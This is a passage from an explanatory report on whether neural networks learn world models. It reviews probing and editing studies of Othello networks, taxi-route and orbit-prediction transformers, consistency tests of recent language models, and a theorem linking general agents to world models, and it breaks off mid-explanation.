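Even a simple probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add three conditions:

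- A world model is learned if no equally simple function could read the same facts from the network's input. If each column of the building had its own wall colour, a weighted sum of pixel values might already reveal the column.
- It is emergent if no equally simple function could read those facts from the network's output. A network trained to report its column must have the column somewhere inside, so finding it there is no surprise.
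- It is causal if the second part of the network uses it. To test this, researchers change the internal activity so that the probe reads column 5 instead of column 3. The robot should then steer as if it were in column 5.

The first condition excludes more than one might expect, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. Other researchers had found that a linear probe can read places and dates from a language model's activity, but Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the model learned a map of them.

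Their example of a causal model is a single neuron in a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activity tracked how positive the review was. The network wrote positive text when researchers fixed this activity at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. The neuron does not determine the next character, so this model explains only one aspect of the output.

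These conditions don't concern accuracy, so a network that makes mistakes can still have a world model. The tic-tac-toe lookup table has none, even though it predicts perfectly. A network can meet the conditions approximately and still use heuristics for part of its task. Li and colleagues suspect that a general-purpose network will at best have "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

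The criteria also require only a state, not the dynamics that a world model in reinforcement learning usually includes.

### Othello from lists of moves

The best-known application of probes is to Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a new disc and another of the player's discs enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, the enclosed discs flip to the player's colour. Every move must flip at least one disc, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs that may be several squares away.

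In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next move in a game. The network received only the names of the squares played so far, such as C5 or F4. It was never given a board, the rules or the fact that C4 is next to C5. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93% before training.

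The network could not have memorised whole games. The researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on unfiltered games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. A probe that was a small two-layer network was wrong on only 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

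To test whether the network used this board, the researchers adjusted its internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal predictions and missing legal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The training games contained no such boards, so the network cannot have stored the right moves for them.

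This is strong evidence for a causal model. The model also appears to be emergent, since many different boards allow the same list of legal moves. It was less clear that the network itself had computed the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that a nonlinear probe might compute it from simpler information in the network.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by probing for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. This change raised the accuracy of a linear probe from 75% to as much as 99.6%.

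The network predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. Suppose one of its internal numbers is +1 when a square holds a disc of the player about to move and −1 when it holds an opponent's disc. Then +1 means a black disc when Black is to move and a white disc when White is. No fixed weight can convert this number into the disc's colour, but a two-layer probe can do so by combining it with information about whose turn it is.

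Knowing this also made it easier to edit the board. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity changed a disc's owner and reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method, which adjusted the activity step by step, reduced it to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues could also erase a disc, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

A failed probe may therefore mean that researchers looked for the wrong fact. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white is the natural description for a person watching the game but not for this network. A successful probe can also mislead, because some facts about the board are easy to infer from the moves. A square outside the central four is empty until its name appears in the list of moves, so identifying empty squares doesn't require working out any flips.

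*How High Is 0.6? (2026)* addresses this problem by measuring how much of the board one can predict without computing flips. Its most detailed summary of a game records who played on each square and how long ago, which gives the board as it would be if discs never changed colour. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the network tracks flips only if it exceeds the accuracy of predictions made from this summary. By this measure too, the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probe labels discs as "mine" and "yours".

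A network does not have to be large to acquire such a board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers (2023)* reports that even a one-layer network played legal moves about 95% of the time. Editing the board worked about as well in a four-layer network with a single attention head per layer as in the original, which has eight layers with eight heads each. (An attention head is the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence.)

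But the network's internal board does not explain all of its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the original network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board became correct, and that this happened more often towards the end. When few empty squares are left, most of them are likely to be legal, so a shortcut can replace much of the calculation. Editing the board in the second half of the game still changed the predictions as expected, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

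### A board made by local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT (2025)* summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But probes and edits do not show how the network carries out either step.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a report on an online forum, traced some of the calculations neuron by neuron. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often correct, because the move may have just captured those discs. But the neuron's response doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. The rule also applies only to those squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

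The second step seems to work in a similar way. A move is legal if the board contains one of 1,036 patterns, each an empty square with a line of discs leading away from it. The researchers found 610 neurons that detected groups of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because edge and corner squares are rarely available early in the game. The researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside these rules, but they thought a bag of independent heuristics was the most likely explanation.

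The network may work this way because of its architecture. A person would start with the opening position and update the board after each move. A game can require up to 60 successive updates, but the network has only eight layers in which to make them. It also finishes computing the board for the previous move in a late layer, too late to use it as the starting point for the current move. Applying many local rules at once may therefore be a good solution. One commenter on the report judged the method close to optimal for the network's architecture.

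"Bag of heuristics" and "world model" therefore both describe the Othello network. Its encoder uses heuristics to compute the board state, which the later layers use. The network lacks a separate dynamics model, so to find out what a move would do, one has to add it to the list of moves and let the network compute the whole board again.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar finding for arithmetic in language models. Some neurons raise the scores of all answers in a certain range, and others raise the scores of answers with certain digits. To add 47 and 85, for example, one neuron might raise the scores of answers from 125 to 135, and another the scores of answers ending in 2. Only 132 fits both, so the model can give the right answer without carrying a digit. These rules lead directly to an answer, so there is less reason to call them a world model than in the Othello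 case.

A network can also learn more than such heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They found that it internally represents the best moves later in a line of play, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

### Same place, same future

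Tests of a network's outputs can also be misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Any move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

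The trouble is that two different positions can allow the same next moves for a long time. Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead with two tests:

- The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. The network should recognise the continuations that are possible after one but not the other.

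Together, the tests check whether the network groups histories roughly as the causal states described in an earlier section do, except that two histories need only allow the same continuations, not give them the same probabilities.

The researchers applied the tests to networks that had learned routes through Manhattan. They generated routes between the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training example consisted of the start, the destination and a series of compass directions. The first of three training sets contained 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the length of each street to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks.

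The best network for the first set had 89 million weights, and those for the other two had 1.5 billion. All three gave valid directions for 96–99% of new trips. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also read the current intersection from each network, but the new tests gave a very different picture:

| Training routes | Probe reads the intersection | Compression score | Distinguishing continuations recognised | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn |
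|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 20% | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 24% | 96% | 52% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

At every turn in the detour test, there was a 1% chance that the network's choice would be replaced by a random legal one, and the network had to find its way from there. A long trip has many turns, so its chance of including at least one detour was higher than 1%. Quanta Magazine inaccurately described the test as randomly blocking 1% of the streets.

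The shortest routes in the training set averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of trips that long would have no detour at all. The network completed 69% of trips, so if the test routes were of similar length, almost every detour must have led to failure.

The network trained on random walks, however, still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were replaced. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map was incoherent. They used the real intersections and added a false street only when a route did not fit the real streets. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others would have to pass above other streets. When the researchers instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan. The network's errors were therefore not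 just random mistakes in following a correct map.

The compression test is strict, so the network's score of 0.50 does not mean that half of its map was wrong. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled 30 continuations and counted a single disagreement as failure. If each continuation had 40 turns, the network would have 1,200 chances to fail per pair. It would then score about 0.50 even if it disagreed with itself on only one turn in 1,700, with each disagreement independent of the others.

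The test also depends on a threshold, because a turn counted as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A legal turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another would therefore count as a contradiction. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds and other ways of deciding which turns to accept, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model (2026)* calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences instead. The detour results are more informative than the exact scores, because a network that fails after a detour is of little use to a driver who misses a turn.

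The taxi study also shows a limit of probes. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, a probe could read the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time, but the networks could not use that information reliably after an unexpected turn. The accurate probe result did not show that the rest of the network would use the position correctly in every situation.

### Random games and championship games

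Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks from the 2022 study, one trained on random legal games and the other on games between expert players. The difference was even larger than in Manhattan:

| Training games | Compression score | Distinguishing continuations recognised | Valid games with a 1% chance of a detour at each move | Valid games with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 100% | 99% | 97% |
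| Championship games | 0.00 | 27% | 66% | 5% |

Here a detour replaced the network's move with another legal one. Without detours, both networks produced valid games almost every time. Li and colleagues had found in 2022 that the board was harder to read from the championship network. Their best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games.

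One explanation is that predicting random games requires more knowledge of the rules than predicting expert games. When every legal move is equally likely, the network can reach the lowest loss only by working out exactly which moves are legal, which can depend on discs anywhere on the board. Experts choose only a few of the legal moves and avoid many positions altogether, so a network can predict much of their play from familiar patterns.

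But the random training set also had 20 million games, nearly 180 times as many as the roughly 112,000 in the championship training set. The championship network might simply have had too little data, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

The Manhattan results suggest that the quantity of training data is not the whole explanation. The set with simulated traffic had more than ten times as many routes as the set of shortest routes, though of much the same kind, and the network trained on it was much larger. That network still did worse than the one trained on shortest routes, both on the compression test and after detours. Random walks, which take turns that an efficient driver would avoid, did help, but that set was the largest of the three, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

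The compression and distinction tests are also somewhat unfair to networks trained on expert play. A network that predicts expert moves well should give a terrible but legal move a probability below 1%, and the tests then count that move as forbidden. The detour test avoids this problem because the network may continue with any legal moves. The network's failures on the detour test show that it had not learned rules that hold outside the positions experts usually reach.

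### General models in late 2026

The Othello and Manhattan networks were the main examples behind Quanta Magazine's 2025 verdict on bags of heuristics. They had between 25 million and 1.5 billion weights, and each learned from only one kind of sequence. They show that a network can predict accurately without a coherent model, but they cannot show what much larger networks learn from text, images and code about many subjects.

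Vafa and colleagues also tested some general language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. When two sets of clues leave the same seating arrangements possible, a model should accept any further clue after both sets or after neither. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53, for a version of Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights. These results are better evidence about general models than results from a network trained on taxi routes, but all eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

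*From Word to World (2025)* tested how well language models predict the next state of text-based environments. After training on recorded transitions, open models were 99% accurate in a simulated household and 98% accurate in a set of simulated science tasks. Models that instead received only a few examples in the prompt levelled off at around 55% on a simulated shopping site. The models could learn the dynamics of structured environments very well, but their general training had not given them a reliable model of every environment. High accuracy on single steps also doesn't show how quickly errors build up over a long sequence.

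In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answered questions that are easy for most people. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each (16 out of 16).

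| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

All five models could answer at least one question in almost every family, so they rarely lacked the skill altogether. Failing one question was also a weak predictor of failing the others in its family. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would get all 16 answers right in about 77% of families (0.938⁴). It did so in 80.5%, which is only slightly higher.

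A bag of local rules would produce isolated failures like these, just as the Othello neuron's rule works in one row and not in the next, but so would a system with a good world model if it sometimes misread its input. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and rarely failed the other three, which suggests that something about that version was hard to read.

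When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score for complete families rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. The difference also suggests that many of these failures may come from the encoder, since further reasoning starts from the wrong state if the encoder has put an object in the wrong place. Such failures would be weak evidence about the dynamics model.

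A smaller group of errors, about 8% of wrong answers, looks more like specialised association. In these, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the usual answer to a well-known riddle after the examiners had changed the condition that answer depends on.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the exam is not a random sample of everyday questions. Perfect consistency is also an unfair requirement for having a world model. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, and their mistakes presumably don't mean that they lacked a model of coffee mugs. Nobody tested them repeatedly on the variants.

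A more direct test would give current models two different histories that lead to the same situation and check whether their predictions about what follows are the same. Neither *From Word to World* nor *Humanity's First Exam* does this. Researchers with access to a model's weights could also look for the state inside the model and edit it, as researchers did with Othello. Outsiders who can only send questions to a commercial model have to rely on its behaviour. In the seating puzzles, Vafa and colleagues could not see the probabilities behind each answer, so they had to ask the models which statements were possible.

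## Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Kepler's rules predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law covers comets, tides and falling apples. Since either account can predict where a planet will be next, orbits are a good test of what a network learns when its training rewards only prediction.

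### A network that predicts planets

Some of the researchers behind the Manhattan taxi study ran this test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. A training example listed 1,000 positions, taking the bodies in turn at intervals of either a week or six months. Each position had two coordinates, so the training set contained 20 billion tokens.

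The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun. The researchers cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide, and the network predicted the next bin. They also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well.

On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

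The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. The program that generated the data used Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a few examples to new cases in one way rather than another. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a world model should extend new examples according to the states in that model. For example, if the camera robot reaches a cell from the kitchen and is told that the cell is dusty, it should also expect dust there when it arrives from the stairs.

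Their inductive bias probe measures this tendency. It is simplest for an environment with a limited number of states:

1. The researchers give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
2. They fine-tune the network, which means training it further, on 100 sequences with these labels.
3. They record its outputs for other sequences.
4. They return to the original network and repeat the process with new random labels, for 100 runs in total.
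5. They compare the outputs for pairs of sequences across all the runs.

The comparison gives two scores:

- R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )
- D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Here m is the fine-tuned network, x and x′ are two sequences, and φ(x) is the state that x leads to. R-IB is high if the network treats sequences alike when they lead to the same state, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

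The scores resemble the compression and distinction tests from the taxi study, but the probe measures how a network learns something new rather than what it already predicts.

For orbits, the state consists of six numbers: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and one for each of the two masses. The labels were weighted sums of these numbers. The researchers compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

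### Five false laws

Vafa and colleagues also tested directly whether the network had learned the law of gravity. They fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems with one planet each. To find out what law its outputs followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data. They ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions:

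| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Formulas 2, 3 and 5 do not include distance, and none of their values can vary by as much as a factor of two. The true force is about 20,000 times as strong at 0.3 AU, the smallest orbit size in the data, as at 42 AU, the largest.

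When the researchers applied the same procedure to an oracle's predictions, they recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the search did not cause the failure. A lack of labels did not cause it either. Because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, the researchers included two labelled points from every test system in the training data, and the network only had to work out how the force changed with distance. In a further experiment with two bodies of similar mass, the search returned m₁/eʳ, which weakens with distance but falls much too fast far from the star.

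Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five formulas describe one fine-tuned network on random samples from the same test set. The network's outputs may follow no short formula, and the search may have fitted chance features of each sample.

A smaller test covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five orbits with ten force values per orbit, but was not told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

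### States that allow the same next move

The researchers also applied the probe to Othello and to movement along a line. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares the line to a row of lily pads on which a frog calls "left", "right" or "stay" as it moves. The state is the pad the frog is on, but the network receives only the calls. At either end of the row, one of the calls is impossible.

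With five pads, every network's top prediction was always a legal call. The probe scores were lower, as these results for a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, show:

| Network | Five pads: R-IB | Five pads: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
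| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The transformer did worse on the lily-pad task than each of the other four architectures in the study. Those four update an internal state after each token, which suits a task where a frog moves one pad at a time.

Training the transformer to predict Othello moves left its R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB. But it also raised the transformer's accuracy on a new task, judging which player had more discs, from 75% to 96%. So a network with low scores can still have learned something useful about the board.

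Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping states that allow the same next tokens. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Every network showed this pattern in both environments. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

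Such groups are too coarse for predicting further ahead. Pads 2 and 4 both allow all three calls, but the frog can go right twice only from pad 2. A transformer can still always predict a legal call, because it has access to the whole list of calls and can work out again at each step which ones are legal. Next-token training may therefore do little to make it keep the pad's number in the form that fine-tuning later uses.

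### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit network's failure to the format of its data. Before training, each of the 7,000 bins is represented by a list of 768 random numbers. Nothing in these numbers indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits that pass through them.

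Liu and colleagues took the weights that Vafa and colleagues released and trained linear probes to read each bin's coordinate from its 768 numbers. The R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. On a map 100 AU wide, this is a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds of points. They argue that a network cannot reliably compute the distance r from such a map, let alone 1/r².

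To see what such a map depends on, they trained small transformers on sine waves, with D training tokens and a vocabulary of V bins. The quality of the map followed a simple relation:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^−1.15 · V^1.33

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and making up for this takes about 2.2 times as much data. With 1,000 bins, the relation gives an R² of about 0.87 for 10,000 tokens and 0.99 for 100,000 tokens. Representing each bin with more than about eight numbers made little difference.

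The relation comes from experiments with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens. If it held for 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, the orbit network's map would have been almost perfect. In larger experiments with 7,000 bins, Liu and colleagues found that adding data helped less and less, while cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. But with very few bins, the positions become too coarse.

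Continuous coordinates avoid the problem because the map is already in the input. But with them, small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, much as Dreamer 4's designers did with past frames. With the best settings for each format, continuous coordinates gave more accurate predictions than bins at every training set size. Without the noise, they could do worse than bins on large training sets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had preferred bins.

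But the poor map cannot be the whole explanation. The original network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have encoded precise information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a map could exist in a form a linear probe cannot read.

### Ellipses from a long context, forces from a short one

Even with continuous coordinates and noise, the networks did not become Newtonian. Liu and colleagues then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network could use. Their planets orbited a fixed star, always with GM = 1, where M is the star's mass. Linear probes looked for the force on the planet and for the geometry of its ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes:

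| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At intermediate lengths, the networks changed gradually from one pattern to the other. The orbits and the loss stayed the same, so the difference came from the architecture alone.

An approximation for short time steps helps explain the result:

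rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM · (rₜ / |rₜ|³) · Δt²

Here r is the planet's position relative to the star and Δt is the time between observations. The terms 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The remaining term, the gravitational force per unit of the planet's mass, bends the path towards the star. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate this bend. One hundred positions cover between one and nine full orbits, so a network that receives them can instead fit the ellipse and continue along it.

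The longer contexts also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours fitting an ellipse if the network's context can hold many points.

The force readings need some caution. Rearranging the approximation shows that the x and y components of the force are weighted sums of the last two positions and the predicted next one. A linear probe could therefore compute them wherever the network holds those three positions, even if the network contained no separate record of the force. The strength of the force is better evidence of such a record, because it is not a weighted sum of positions and the probes recovered it just as well. Unlike the Othello researchers, Liu and colleagues did not edit the force inside the network to see whether the network's predictions changed.

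They also did not repeat the inductive bias probe, and their data were simpler than the original solar systems. Their experiments show that context length can determine which quantities a network represents, but they do not show that the same changes would have made the original network pass the original test.

### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, propose that the original test destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network fixed and used a linear probe to read the force from one of its deep layers. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation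 of 0.05.

Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning the network on data with only one star mass weakened its record of the planet's speed and distance from the star but left its record of mass intact.

The frozen network did not contain a clean version of Newton's law either. For Venus, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and for Uranus, the predicted strength was off by about 70%. The best formula symbolic regression found for the probe's readings had a 1/r² term, but also extra sine terms.

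The results are compatible, because a network can contain information about the force without using it to learn a new task. Similarly, a probe could read information from the taxi networks that the networks could not use. The failed fine-tuning matters to someone who wants to adapt a network to new problems. But the method of adaptation may have caused part of that failure, because training only the last layer raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.65.

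The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says the right law is "impossible to learn" without the added biases. The readings from the frozen network suggest that this is too strong, at least for approximate information about force. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt this claim. They kept the 7,000 bins and the long context, but expressed each planet's position relative to its star. They also trained the network to predict how its internal activity for a planet would change when the planet moved.

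They then fine-tuned the network on 25 labelled forces per orbit and compared the predicted directions with the true ones, scoring 1 for the correct direction and 0 for a perpendicular one. The average score was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the standard format and objective. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.41 and 0.27. These results come from a single training run and are far from Newton's law, but they suggest that the coordinate format and the objective can matter even when the bins and the context length stay the same.

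### Is an ellipse already a world model?

Fitting an ellipse compresses observations and predicts later ones, so it largely meets the definition of a world model used here. If GM is known, the fit needs four numbers: the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's place on it. A Newtonian description also needs four, two for position and two for velocity. Each set can be calculated from the other, so either is enough to predict these orbits.

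The ellipse even has simpler dynamics, because three of the numbers that describe it never change and the fourth changes over time according to a fixed rule. A network that learned both the ellipse and how the fourth number changes would have recovered the rule that Vafa and colleagues used to generate their data.

Knowing the shape of the path would not be enough to predict an orbit. Liu (2026), in *Physics 2*, describes a transformer that learned circular motion. Its predictions followed the correct path for the first few steps, then stayed roughly on the circle but jumped from place to place. The network had learned the shape of the path, but not a dynamics model that worked for more than a few steps.

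The force law is more general because it describes each small step instead of the whole path. If a spacecraft fires its engine, we can add the engine's acceleration to the step equation, whereas the ellipse has to be fitted again. Near two stars, the path is usually not an ellipse, but we can still calculate it by adding the two stars' pulls at each step. The same law also applies to a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, whose path is an open curve.

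This generality is an advantage of Newton's law, and it's less clear that the short-context network shares it. Liu and colleagues only speculate that such a network would cope better with situations outside its training data. They tested it on ellipses around one star of fixed mass, without the engines or second stars that could have made learning forces more useful.

### Do the added biases give away the answer?

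Continuous coordinates and noisy contexts would suit most moving objects, so they reveal almost nothing about gravity. The context length of two is a more specific hint, because Liu and colleagues chose it knowing that Newton's law gives the next position from the last two. A researcher who didn't know the law and chose the context length by prediction accuracy would have picked a long one and ended up with a model that fits ellipses.

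The hint is still small, because choosing one context length out of 100 supplies at most seven bits of information, and it does not specify that the pull points towards the star or weakens with the square of the distance. By comparison, Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others that recovered the law of gravitation using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

The fixed star mass also helped. In the original data, star masses ranged from half to five times the sun's, and two positions are not enough to work out how strongly a star pulls. The network would need either the mass as an input or at least a third position, to work out how much the path bends. The camera robot might need a much longer history to tell its two corridors apart. A short context is therefore a useful bias only if the last few observations determine the state, and a researcher studying an unknown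 environment may not know whether they do.

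## Varied goals and long horizons as a pressure: the theorems

The orbit networks had only one task, predicting the next position, and fitting an ellipse was enough for it. For an agent with many tasks, a shortcut that works for one goal may be useless for the next. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment responds to its actions.

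They use "world model" for any approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with a limit on its error. For the robot in the 100-cell building, this would be a list of the probabilities that each move takes it from each cell to each other cell. The list doesn't have to be compact, and the agent doesn't have to consult it, so their definition is broader than this report's.

### The premises

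The theorem makes assumptions about the environment, the goals and the agent:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state directly and can get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities never change.
- The simplest goal is to be in one of a set of states, possibly while taking a particular action. It can apply now, at the next step or at any later time. Simple goals can follow one another in a fixed order, and "or" can join alternative sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
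- The agent's policy takes the history and a goal and returns one action, with no randomness. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can deal with a faulty machine either by carrying out a sequence of repair steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

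These premises concern only what the agent achieves, not its architecture or training, and they do not require it to plan. But they are demanding because they cover every goal up to a given depth, including many that nobody would set. The proof uses only a small family of these goals for each transition.

### The error bound

Theorem 1 states that for n greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

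|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. For an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the limit at the same depth is 0.32. At depth 501, the limit for this agent falls to 0.1. Even a poor agent must therefore contain accurate information if it maintains its low success rate on very long goals. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

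Long goals require accuracy because small differences in probability add up. Whether a move works 70% or 75% of the time hardly matters to a robot that will try it once. But over 20 attempts, the difference can change which of two plans is better, and the proof relies on this.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose the robot moves east from cell 37 and reaches cell 38 with probability 0.7. Otherwise its wheels slip and it stays where it is. An examiner who does not know the 0.7 can find it as follows:

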